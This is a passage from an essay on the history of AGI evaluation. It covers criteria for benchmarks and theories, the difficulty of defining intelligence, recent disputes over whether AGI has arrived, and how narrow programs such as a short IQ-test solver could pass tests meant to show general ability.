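Low cost and simplicity affect whether people will adopt a benchmark, though they have little to do with the nature of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's list barely considers adoption. Rohrer also gave practicality much more weight than they did. Legg and Hutter could give their measure a "no" for "practical" and still rank it first, whereas Rohrer wrote that a benchmark nobody could compute would have no practical value, however excellent it was otherwise.

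Several of these properties conflict, most clearly breadth and low cost, because somebody has to design, run and score every additional task. Rohrer's partial solution was to hold competitions, in which many teams share the cost of one set of equipment and judges. That makes each entry cheaper, but a broad competition still costs more than a narrow one.

Testing how well someone learns can also make a test less objective. In a dynamic test for people, the examiner sets a problem, comments on the answer and sees whether the next attempt is better. This takes more of the examiner's time and gives the examiner more influence over the result. Legg and Hutter thought a program could take over the examiner's role in tests for machines.

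A benchmark that measures a single, easily scored quantity can also rank systems in the wrong order. Rohrer noted that rats sometimes outperform people at weighing risks and rewards. If a benchmark scored only the reward collected, a machine at the level of a rat might therefore rank above one at the level of a human.

Fitness was the hardest characteristic to achieve, because a benchmark can only reflect the AGI community's goals if the community has agreed on some, and Rohrer admitted that it had not. He suggested that researchers might instead choose a benchmark first, improve their systems against it and let the long-term goal emerge from that work, though they would need a good deal of confidence in the benchmark. He also warned that researchers might be tempted to favour benchmarks on which their own systems did well. He advised them to settle for several benchmarks, each useful to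 many groups, rather than wait for one that everybody would embrace. This is sensible, but two groups that lead on different benchmarks can each say they are ahead.

### Criteria for theories

All of these properties apply to tests of a working system. In the mid-2000s many AGI projects were still designs, and researchers needed a way to judge the ideas behind them before there was much to run. A good theory can have a poor first implementation, and a program can do well for reasons unrelated to its builders' theory.

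The most detailed set of criteria for theories came from psychology. Allen Newell, a founder of AI and of the Soar project, thought researchers on the mind had become absorbed in narrow questions. In 1980 and again in 1990, he listed thirteen things a complete theory of human cognition should account for. In 2003 the psychologist John Anderson and the computer scientist Christian Lebiere condensed the two lists into twelve criteria, proposed a way to check each one, and called the result the Newell test. They used it to grade classical connectionism and their own cognitive architecture, ACT-R. Classical connectionism explains thought through networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. ACT-R combines explicit rules and facts with numerical quantities that determine which ones it uses.

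| Criterion | What the theory has to show | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | It can in principle carry out any computation, allowing for human slips | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | It can respond as fast as people do | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | It produces useful behaviour in the real world | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | It still performs well as its store of knowledge grows | Worse | Mixed |
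| Dynamic behaviour | It can cope with a changing environment | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | It can make everyday inferences and analogies | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | It is ready for a language proficiency test | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | It explains effects such as subliminal perception | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | It covers the main kinds of human learning | Better | Better |
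| Development | It explains how abilities grow in children | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | It has something to say about how the mind evolved | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Its parts correspond to parts of the brain | Best | Worse |

Each theory received one Best, four Betters, two Mixeds, four Worses and one Worst, so the Newell test produced no winner. Its purpose was to show where each theory needed work. ACT-R's best grade was for speed, because the theory makes precise assumptions about how long each mental step takes. It received a low grade for language because it had scattered models of particular phenomena, whereas connectionists had a general account of how people acquire language.

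Anderson and Lebiere graded their own theory, as Legg and Hutter had rated their own measure, and the grades were a matter of judgement. They could propose fairly definite checks for some criteria, such as having a system read a passage and answer questions about it, but for development they could suggest only looking at particular cases. They expected other researchers to dispute the grades. The Newell test makes the grounds of a judgement explicit, so critics can argue about one criterion at a time, but the grades still depend on judgement. The test also assumes that the goal is to explain the human mind. An engineer who wants a generally intelligent machine has no obvious reason to care whether its parts correspond to the human brain.

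The cognitive scientist Niels Taatgen raised a more basic objection in *Poppering the Newell Test* (2004). He argued that the test rewards a theory for the areas it covers, when it should exclude false predictions. The title alludes to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. The criterion of flexible behaviour illustrates the problem. A framework that can carry out any computation would do well on this criterion, but it would predict nothing, because it could imitate any result a psychologist might find, including results that no person would ever produce. Taatgen thought researchers could still base a stricter test on Newell's list.

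Pei Wang proposed criteria for AGI itself. According to Wang and Goertzel, his closing chapter in their 2012 volume held that a theory of intelligence should be correct (in agreement with what is known about human intelligence), concrete (clear about how to build a machine) and compact (simple in structure and content). Wang wanted researchers to balance the three, since pursuing any one alone leads to odd results. AIXI, for instance, is extremely compact, but no one can build it as defined. A complete simulation of a brain might agree with everything known about people and still be far too complicated to explain anything. His criteria don't specify how much compactness is worth how much correctness, so two researchers could accept all three and still rank the same theories differently.

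Wang's 2010 paper combined two ways of judging systems, comparing them with people and analyzing the underlying model. A message he sent to the AGI mailing list in May 2007 helps to explain why he wanted both. He wrote that a system that assumes it has sufficient resources is not intelligent, however good its results (quoted in Tintner, 2007). A test score cannot reveal that assumption, so somebody has to examine the design. But a system whose design rests on reasonable assumptions can still behave nothing like a mind, and a comparison with people can reveal this.

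### Comparing without measuring

In the same message, Wang wrote that it was too early to measure intelligence numerically, although researchers could use the term comparatively. He developed this distinction much later, in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argued that if people can measure a property, they can compare any two things that have it, but the reverse does not hold. A comparison may work for some pairs and not for others, and there may be no natural unit. If one pupil beats another in every subject, a teacher can call her the better student without adding up marks. If she is ahead in mathematics but behind in French, the teacher first has to decide how much each subject counts.

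Wang applied this to versions of NARS, his own reasoning system. Other things being equal, he counts a version as more intelligent if its internal language can express more, if it has more rules of inference, or if it has more ways to sense and act. These comparisons don't require a test. They give only a partial order, however, because two versions can't be ranked if one has more rules and the other has more senses.

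He also separated a system's skill from the rate at which it acquires skill. If S(t) is its score on some set of problems at time t, the average rate of improvement since an earlier time t₀ is

rate = [S(t) − S(t₀)] / (t − t₀)

A program that scored 90 ten weeks ago and still scores 90 has more skill than one that rose from 20 to 50 in the same period, but the first has not improved, while the second has gained three points a week. Wang regards this rate of improvement as closer to what people mean by intelligence. The original IQ had a similar form. Psychologists divided a child's mental age by her actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Wang argues that a person's score is a rough guide to their rate of learning because everyone starts with similar abilities. A program's score is not such a guide, because a programmer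 can supply any amount of skill at the start.

The rate still depends on the scale. Rising from 20 to 50 may be much easier than rising from 90 to 91, so comparing two rates can mislead unless a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale.

Wang accepted a numerical measure of intelligence only as a rank. If a system is more intelligent than 70 percent of the systems it has been compared with, its "IQ" is 70 until the group changes. He also denied that any common benchmark could be meaningful for systems whose builders have very different ideas of intelligence. This fits his view that such projects have different aims, but it also protects NARS from most outside competition. He wrote that comparing NARS with people or animals was closer to comparing two versions of NARS than to comparing it with other AI systems, but a researcher who does not share his definition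 of intelligence has little reason to agree.

### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, doubted that an objective definition was possible. He argued this on the mailing list in April 2007, after Goertzel had repeated his own definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Goertzel's example was the goal of getting good grades in the environment of an online university. Loosemore replied that it would take a whole intelligence just to work out what "getting good grades" means. If "goal" can only mean whatever an intelligent being would regard as a goal, then defining intelligence in terms of goals is circular. He made the same objection to the standard approach in AI textbooks, which describe intelligence in terms of "agents" and "goals" and present this as rigorous.

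On April 26 Loosemore issued a challenge, which Tintner's message also reproduces. He wrote that every definition he had seen had one of three flaws. Some contained a term that only an intelligence could interpret. Others were so broad that an algorithm for optimising anything at all would count as intelligent. Hutter's was purely mathematical, and Loosemore saw no basis for comparing it with anything in the real world.

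Wang replied on May 15. He granted that it takes intelligence to recognise a goal, but people form all their concepts with their intelligence, he argued, so by Loosemore's standard every meaningful definition would be circular. He added that "goal" is at least simpler and clearer than "intelligence." He wanted a definition to be clear, simple, instructive and close to everyday usage, but he expected none to be perfect because these requirements often conflict. He agreed with Loosemore that a definition under which all computers are already intelligent would be useless. He defended Hutter's use of mathematics but rejected his assumption of unlimited resources.

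The speech trials support Wang's answer to the charge of circularity. NIST compared the systems against an accurate transcript, which someone who understood English had to produce. Deciding what a speaker said takes intelligence, but once the transcript existed, anyone could count the errors, and a laboratory could not improve its score by disagreeing about what a word is.

Legg and Hutter's framework goes further, because a tester can use it to score an agent without using the word "goal." The environment sends the agent observations and a numerical reward, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed. A correct guess wins both coins, so the reward is either one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the chance of exactly one head is one half, and the chance of no heads or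 of two is one quarter each. A player who always guesses "one" wins an average of 50 cents a round, while a player who always guesses "two" wins 25 cents. A program can run the game and keep score without anyone having to interpret what the player is trying to do.

However, a person chose to reward a correct guess with a dollar. Legg and Hutter concede that, strictly speaking, "reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment," since the universe contains no rewards for particular agents. They write that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret that state, and that they left it out for convenience. Reward also has a practical drawback familiar from work with animals. When a rat fails a test, the experimenter cannot easily tell whether it was unable to solve the problem or had not yet learned what earned it food.

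Rich Sutton, a leading researcher on learning from reward, later accepted part of what Loosemore had said. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 piece in which Sutton followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a goal as a property of a system's interaction with an observer. A system has a goal if thinking of it that way is useful for understanding its behaviour. On this view goals depend on an observer, but observers can check whether the description helps them, for instance by using it to predict what the system will do next.

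Loosemore's objection therefore does not refute the claim that a test can give the same result whoever runs it, because designers can make all the decisions that need intelligence beforehand and publish them with the test. The objection is much stronger against the claim that a formal definition can show, without anyone's judgement, that the agents with the highest scores are the intelligent ones. To support that step, Legg and Hutter collected ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them from psychologists, picked out what the definitions had in common, and argued rather than proved that their formula captured it.

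## Disagreement about what was to be built

Legg and Hutter could defend their formula only by first saying what intelligence is. A researcher who wanted something else from a machine had little reason to accept it, and many AGI researchers did want something else. This suggests an explanation for the missing criterion, with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A criterion for judging systems presupposes a goal, because a system can only be better for some purpose.
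2. AGI researchers had different goals.
3. Therefore no single criterion could judge all of their systems.

Wang (2019) states the problem most fully in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes arguments he had been making since 1994. He wrote that people with different ideas of what "AI" means have little chance of agreeing on how to build it, or on evaluation criteria, benchmark tests and milestones. Competing schools are normal in science, but in his view researchers in other sciences at least agree on which problems to study. The speech trials fit this account, because every laboratory that entered wanted accurate transcripts, so NIST could rank them by counting errors.

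### Five meanings of "AI"

AI researchers broadly want to make a computer similar to the human mind, and Wang distinguishes five views of how it should be similar. He describes a person or a computer by three sequences: what it perceives (P), its internal states (S) and what it does (A). In the table, lowercase letters stand for a single percept or action, C for the computer and H for the human. The last column shows where Wang placed the thirteen projects in his 2007 talk.

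| Meaning | What has to be similar | In symbols | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, outputs and everything in between, as in a working model of the brain | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Sᶜ ≈ Sᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | CAM-Brain, HTM |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs, whatever happens inside | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | ACT-R |
| Capability | The solutions to particular problems | pᶜ ≈ pᴴ, aᶜ ≈ aᴴ | Cyc |
| Function | The way an ability, such as planning, turns a problem into a solution | fᶜ ≈ fᴴ, where a = f(p) | Cog, LIDA, Novamente, Polyscheme, SNePS, Soar |
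| Principle | The rule that turns a lifetime of experience into a lifetime of actions | Fᶜ ≈ Fᴴ, where A = F(P) | AIXI, NARS, OSCAR |

Function and principle are easy to confuse. Researchers who work on functions take one ability at a time, for example by building a planner that finds a sensible route on any map, while those who look for a principle want to know how all of an agent's experience should shape what it does next, on any kind of problem.

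The five groups would judge a program written in ACT-R to solve the Towers of Hanoi by different criteria. ACT-R researchers compare such a program's results with those of people doing the same task. If it takes about as long as people do and makes mistakes at the same points, it is a success as a model of human behaviour. Someone interested in capability would mark the mistakes against it and prefer a short conventional program that solves the puzzle perfectly. A brain modeller would ask whether its steps correspond to anything neurons do. Someone interested in functions would give it credit for planning and then ask about perception and language. The NARS team would ask whether it had learned the puzzle from its own experience, whereas ACT-R researchers write a separate model for each task.

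Some projects could meet their own goal without making any progress by another group's standards. CAM-Brain's developers defined an artificial brain as a collection of 10,000 to 50,000 interconnected neural-network modules. A machine could meet that definition without solving any problems, while Cyc, which did not resemble a brain, could answer everyday questions.

Each group also faced a standard objection, so none was likely to persuade the others. Wang compares brain modellers to people who confuse flying with flying like a bird, and thinks they rule out many good designs. People who define intelligence by the ability to solve hard problems find that a problem no longer seems to need intelligence once a program has solved it. Those who work on separate functions tend to define each one in a way that makes the parts hard to combine. Critics say that people who look for a general principle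 have "physics envy," because the mind may be too untidy to have one.

Wang argues that these approaches lead to different results and are not parts of one solution. He compares the mind to Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, which looks like a range from the front and a cliff from the side. Both are views of the whole mountain, but a builder who copied one view would not get the other. Even an exact simulation of a brain might not behave like a person, because behaviour also depends on a body and a history.

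The choice also affects what people can expect of AI. If intelligence is a set of solvable problems, machines can exceed human intelligence by solving more of them. If it is a set of principles, Wang argues, a machine may become more powerful than people but will still follow principles that people understand.

Wang's classification supports the second premise, but it also raises a difficulty for the argument, because six of the thirteen projects had the same kind of goal by his count and still had no common test. He notes that projects in the same group differed a great deal. Cog, for example, was a humanoid robot whose builders thought intelligence depends on a body and social contact, while SNePS was a system for reasoning in logic. AIXI and NARS both aimed at a principle, but AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, while NARS assumes that computing power is insufficient.

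Wang's classification was also rough. He put HTM under structure because it copies the brain's neocortex, but its creators held that prediction is the crux of intelligence, which seems to fit his principle category better. Either five categories are too few to capture how the groups' goals differed, or something besides those differences kept the groups from sharing a test.

### How far the definitions differed

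*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, June 2007) is the best-known evidence of disagreement. It lists 71 definitions, of which 18 came from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, and Roger Schank defined it as "getting better over time." Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, and Edward Feigenbaum emphasised quickly finding an adequate solution among an immense number of possibilities. Peter Voss of Adaptive AI emphasised "the ability to learn anything."

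Counting all 71 definitions overstates the disagreement among people building machines. Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which a research team uses to decide what to build. Dictionary definitions never set anyone's research goal, and the psychologists were describing people. Only the AI researchers' 18 definitions are direct evidence for the second premise, and several of those came from outside the AGI community.

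An earlier exchange shows what happened when researchers had to choose. In the spring of 2000, before the first NIST workshop on measuring intelligent systems, Alex Meystel sent his advisers three definitions, which *The Preliminary Discussions* reproduces:

- Intelligence is success in achieving goals in an uncertain environment. James Albus, one of the advisers, had proposed this in 1991.
- Intelligence is self-sustaining functioning, in which a system observes the world, compares it with a goal, acts and observes again.
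- Intelligence is the ability to infer and learn, whether or not the system succeeds at anything.

Walter Freeman, who modelled the dynamics of brains, replied that he preferred self-sustaining functioning but thought it left out the lifelong accumulation of knowledge. He called inference and learning the weakest of the three, because existing adaptive control systems would qualify. John Laird of the Soar project offered Allen Newell's definition, the ability to use what one knows to choose actions that achieve one's goals. Laird explained that a system without knowledge is merely ignorant, while one that fails to use the knowledge it has is stupid. He found this definition close to Albus's but saw no need to include uncertainty, since chess has none and still requires intelligence. John Cherniavsky wanted to define intelligence separately for each domain, because a person can be "car intelligent"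 and know nothing about literature.

The advisers disagreed about whether a thermostat is intelligent. Albus was willing to call it intelligent because it achieves its goal of keeping a room warm. Freeman was not, on the grounds that an intelligent system has to learn through practice. Another adviser, Thomas Whalen, attributed the thermostat's intelligence to its designers. In mid-June the advisers were still arguing about whether intelligence was one thing or several.

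B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University doubted that such questions had a single answer. He imagined a child with three possible mothers, one who supplied the egg, one who carried the pregnancy and one who raised the child. Someone looking for a kidney donor should ask the first, and someone who wants to comfort the child should fetch the third. "Intelligence" likewise combines properties that used to occur together in people and animals, but machines can have some without the others. This is good support for the first premise, because nobody can say which property to test for without knowing why the question matters.

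### What the definitions share

Legg and Hutter drew the opposite lesson from their collection. They thought that many of the definitions expressed the same idea in different words, and they picked out three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They did not list learning or understanding separately, because an agent would need both to succeed so widely.

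The AI researchers' definitions partly support Legg and Hutter's summary. Nine of the 18 use the word "goal," and several others express much the same idea in different words. Many of the psychologists wrote about adapting to new situations, which the summary also covers.

But the summary leaves out limits on time and resources, which some researchers considered essential. Five of the 18 definitions mention speed or limited resources, and Wang makes the condition central by defining intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Hutter and Wang could both accept that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments and still rank their two systems in opposite orders, because Hutter's AIXI is by design the best possible agent when time is unlimited but never produces its first answer under any time limit.

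The definitions have a common core, but it is too loose to serve as a scoring rule. A scoring rule would have to specify the goals, the environments and the time allowed, and the projects differed on these points. Legg and Hutter granted that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct, though some are more precise and general than others.

### Testing without an agreed definition

Rohrer wrote that when outsiders asked AGI researchers what they were trying to do and how they would know when they had done it, the researchers collectively had to answer that they did not yet know. He proposed adopting benchmarks anyway and letting a goal emerge from them, which challenges the first premise.

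Rohrer pointed to DARPA's races for driverless vehicles and to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, which had drawn rival teams into large alliances. With a benchmark, the community would also not have to debate whether to work on vision or logic first, because each team could work on whatever would raise its score most.

The NIST advisers' letters offer some support. Several advisers proposed tests although they could not agree on a definition. George Bekey suggested giving two systems the same tasks on the same model of computer, with comparably skilled programmers. The system that finished sooner, with simpler programs and less memory, would count as more intelligent. Freeman proposed three tasks: detecting explosives by smell, finding fuel in natural surroundings and following a series of spoken or written instructions. He would divide a system's performance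 by the cost of building it, so that needlessly expensive systems would score lower. Meystel welcomed the three tasks, even though he believed in one intelligence and Freeman believed in several.

Rohrer's examples support his case less than they appear to, because Netflix and DARPA had each decided what they wanted before any team entered. He also took a side in the dispute that Wang described, because he preferred to judge systems by tasks. He considered judging them by their likeness to biology, but set that aside for the time being because nobody had made it precise enough to settle an argument. A brain modeller who accepted a purely task-based benchmark would in effect be agreeing to pursue capability instead of structure. A benchmark can settle the goal for everyone who adopts it, but researchers with a different goal have no reason to adopt it.

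IQ testing seems to be a better precedent, because it grew for a century without an agreed definition of intelligence. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, and *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) still described a widely accepted definition of human intelligence as hard to achieve. Psychologists built tests anyway, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory came out of the accumulated data. According to *A Definition of AGI*, the makers of almost all major individually administered intelligence tests had moved towards that theory by the 2000s. A good deal of agreement thus followed the tests, much as Rohrer hoped would happen in AGI.

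But psychologists had two advantages that AGI researchers lacked. They could check scores against later success at school. And because of the general factor in human scores, two psychologists who chose different questions would still rank the same children in a similar order. Different tests might not rank machines so consistently. A test of everyday facts would have favoured Cyc, and a test of learning from experience would have favoured NARS. The history of IQ supports Rohrer's claim that researchers can start testing before they agree on a definition, but it does not show that tests of machines would lead to agreement in the same way.

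### The dispute over whether AGI exists

The most direct attempt to transfer the psychologists' agreement to machines came in 2025. Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors of *A Definition of AGI* defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided human ability into ten domains, adapted tests from psychology and gave each domain a tenth of the total. In the latest version, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored as follows:

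| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and updating it | 2% | 4% |
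| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The definition leaves out physical skills and specialised knowledge that is valuable at work. It uses equal weights to reward breadth, and the total score depends heavily on that choice. A researcher who counted only reading, writing and mathematics would give GPT-5 full marks. One who shared Schank's view that intelligence means getting better over time might look first at long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

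A few months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that AGI had arrived. They started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They rejected several demands that nobody makes of individual people. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, lists four of these: perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike design and superhuman ability. The four researchers sorted the evidence into three ascending levels: adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries. They judged that leading language models had reached the middle level, which most people do not reach.

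Philosophers raised objections the same week in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues defined AGI by what humans can do, but called it human-centred bias when critics included tasks that need a body. Tim Maudlin used the old objection about a table of stored answers to argue that it matters how a machine produces its replies. He also argued that when people infer that another person is intelligent, they rely partly on knowing that the speaker has a human brain.

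Another objection was that language models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. But anyone who equates intelligence with the speed of learning would consider the second player more intelligent. The number of examples a language model needs is therefore either irrelevant or decisive, depending on how intelligence is defined. *Turing cycles* (2026), another philosopher's reply, criticizes Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI," and argues that the question is a bigger problem than their answer.

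Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried to show how much of the dispute comes from the definitions. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against six positions:

| Position | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|
| AGI is a level of task performance | Yes |
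| AGI is a stage on a scale of depth and breadth | No |
| AGI is a humanlike profile of abilities | No |
| AGI is efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| AGI is the ability to replace human workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| "AGI" is not a useful yes-or-no category | No verdict |

Aguilera Briones chose the positions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is now out of date. For learning efficiency, he cited AI researcher François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, on which the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a newer, interactive version, and 99.9 percent in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. An answer could therefore change from "no" to "yes" under the same definition.

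Readers disagree even about how existing frameworks classify current systems. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates systems by depth and breadth. According to Aguilera Briones, it puts leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI." According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it counts current systems as "Competent" narrow AI, below any level of AGI.

Astra's release brought the argument to a wider public. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society, which publishes the AGI community's journal, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, answered Huang with a different standard,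 a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. Completing eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

The disagreement has only partly narrowed since 2007. Hardly anyone in the current dispute wants a machine to copy the structure of the brain, and most participants use an ordinary or well-educated person as the standard of comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from May 2026, also divides general intelligence into cognitive abilities. The remaining differences are close to Wang's other distinctions. Chen and colleagues judge behaviour and capability, Hendrycks and his co-authors examine a list of functions, and Chollet looks for something more like a principle of learning. Views on whether AGI exists show no sign of converging. Anna Ivanova of Georgia Tech told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on which one speaker said that AGI might never happen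 and another said that it already had.

This record counts against the simple form of the argument, because the AGI Society could list Astra's scores on benchmarks in mathematics, computer use and programming without first settling what AGI is. Different goals can explain why researchers have no agreed test for the finished product, but not why AGI groups in the mid-2000s shared almost no tests.

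## Tests that special-purpose programs can pass

AGI researchers also had a reason to distrust the tests they could have shared. Once the tasks in a test are fixed, a programmer can write a program that does those tasks and nothing else. Passing the test is then no evidence of general intelligence, so a group that wants to build it has little reason to enter. This problem would have remained even if every group had wanted to build the same kind of machine.

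### Why a score means less for a machine

People who are good at analogies are usually good at arithmetic and vocabulary too, so an examiner who tests only analogies can infer something about a person's other abilities. She can infer much less from a program's score. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in IQ tests and had no other skill. Legg and Hutter doubted that IQ tests were suitable for machines because a computer might be only a collection of such programs, which nobody would suspect of a human or even an ape.

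Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. A pass changes the odds that a candidate has general ability as follows:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of generally able candidates who pass / share of other candidates who pass)

Suppose 80 percent of generally able people pass a test and 20 percent of other people do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person is generally able by four. But if programmers have built their systems for the test, nearly every system passes, whether it is generally able or not, so a pass barely changes the odds.

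Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explained why few people pass these tests without general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program's skill, however, may come entirely from the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet concluded that skill at a task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks.

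Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) argued in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that researchers could not avoid the problem by choosing the tests that best reflect general ability in people. Skill at completing number series is closely related to *g* in people, yet simple programs do it well. Reading distorted letters probably has little to do with *g*, since people do it without thinking, but it was difficult for programs of the time. A programmer could even write a program that fails the easy questions and solves the difficult ones. The correlations with *g* also come from a population of similar people, and machines have no equivalent population.

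### Chess, IQ tests and conversation

Chess was once the leading candidate for a task that required general intelligence. Allen Newell, describing human players, wrote in 1973 that it involved planning, evaluation, memory, complex perception and several kinds of learning. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible sequences of moves, without most of the abilities on Newell's list. Chollet writes that researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but that neither the program nor that knowledge was useful for anything except similar board games. Hernández-Orallo suggests that it was really the research team, with the help of a powerful computer, that defeated Kasparov.

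A much smaller program could similarly pass IQ tests. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes about 960 lines of code that Pritika Sanghi wrote as an undergraduate project at Monash University. The program looks for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to recognise the type of question, then runs a routine for that type. For a number series, it checks a few familiar patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same amount each time. For a word puzzle, it searches a list of 25,143 words. If asked for two letters that complete "wi.." and begin "..nt," it can try pairs until it finds "se," which gives "wise" and "sent."

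The program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100, with scores ranging from 59 to 112.5. Its developers had written routines for only three of the nine common question types they identified. For questions the program could not handle, they gave it the average score for random guessing. They also rewrote most of the questions in a format it could read.

The program's overall average is somewhat inflated because eight of the twelve tests came from one psychologist, H. J. Eysenck. It averaged about 106 on those and 78 on the other four, and it did worst on tests that relied on language and general knowledge. Unlike a person who scored 106 on Eysenck's tests, the program could not follow a conversation or learn a new card game.

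Sanghi and Dowe also concluded that giving an IQ test requires little more than a list of questions with known answers, whereas a judge in Turing's game can choose each question in light of the last reply. That makes the Turing test harder to prepare for, but programmers still found a way to do well in its public versions. The Loebner Prize restricted the topics of conversation to make the contest easier, which only strengthened entrants' focus on imitating human mistakes. According to Hernández-Orallo, the results of a widely publicised Turing test at the Royal Society in London in 2014 were not significantly different from those of earlier Loebner contests, or even from those of the conversational program ELIZA some fifty years before.

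### An exam handed out in advance

One member of the AGI mailing list complained that researchers there avoided applying their designs to real test problems. Benjamin Johnston, a researcher on the list, replied with several possible reasons, including that it might be better to choose the test problem after building the system. He wrote that teachers rarely hand out an exam beforehand because students would only memorise the answers, and that an AGI builder could just as easily game any formal measure of intelligence. For example, he suspected that a short set of rules for growing branching patterns could produce diagrams that people would swear were highly original.

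Johnston's message shows that AGI researchers were aware of the objection, but it is weaker evidence that the objection kept them from testing, because he wrote only that someone could make this argument and described challenge problems as crucial to his own research. His comparison also suggests a solution, since teachers still give exams but write new questions. The three main ways researchers could make a test harder to prepare for were to include many tasks, keep the tasks secret until the test, or limit what a system knew beforehand.

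Adding tasks to a test means that a special-purpose program takes more work to write, but does not rule one out. A developer who knows fifty tasks in advance can write fifty routines and a switch that chooses among them, which is how Sanghi's program worked on a smaller scale. Psychometric AI, the proposal to give machines every established test of human intelligence, had this weakness. Chollet found the same weakness in the multi-task benchmarks of the 2010s, where developers could still practise on every task.

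Secrecy was a better defence, but its value depended on what researchers kept secret. Sanghi's program had not seen the individual questions in its IQ tests, only questions of the same types. It also scored slightly better than people on the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles whose difficulty Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had calculated mathematically. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo admitted that their research plan had been "hit by a fatal torpedo." The calculation gave the puzzles a precise level of difficulty, but programmers could still prepare for the format. Chollet therefore distinguishes tasks that are new to the system from tasks that are also new to its developers. Only the second kind prevents developers from solving the problem themselves and building in the answer.

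The Hutter Prize for text compression limited prior knowledge by counting the decompression program's size towards the total. In the late 1990s, Dowe and Hajek proposed a similar limit for the Turing test, under which a candidate would also need a concise, compressed representation of the subject. This would exclude an enormous table of stored answers. Such limits are easy to enforce when a program's size is the main concern, but harder to apply to a robot, or to a system whose builders have spent years writing down everyday facts, because someone has to decide which prior knowledge to allow.

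### General Game Playing

The International General Game Playing Competition, which a group at Stanford University ran from 2005, was the most thorough attempt of the period to test programs on unseen tasks. The first contest offered $10,000 to the winner. Programs did not learn which games they would play until a match began, so nobody could build another Deep Blue for it. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, describe how a match works:

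1. A central program sends each player its role, such as white or black, and the complete rules in a logical language. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines, and chess takes several hundred.
2. The players have a fixed time to study the rules.
3. On each turn, every player has to send a legal move before its time runs out, typically after some tens of seconds.
4. The central program works out the new position, and the match continues until the rules declare it over.

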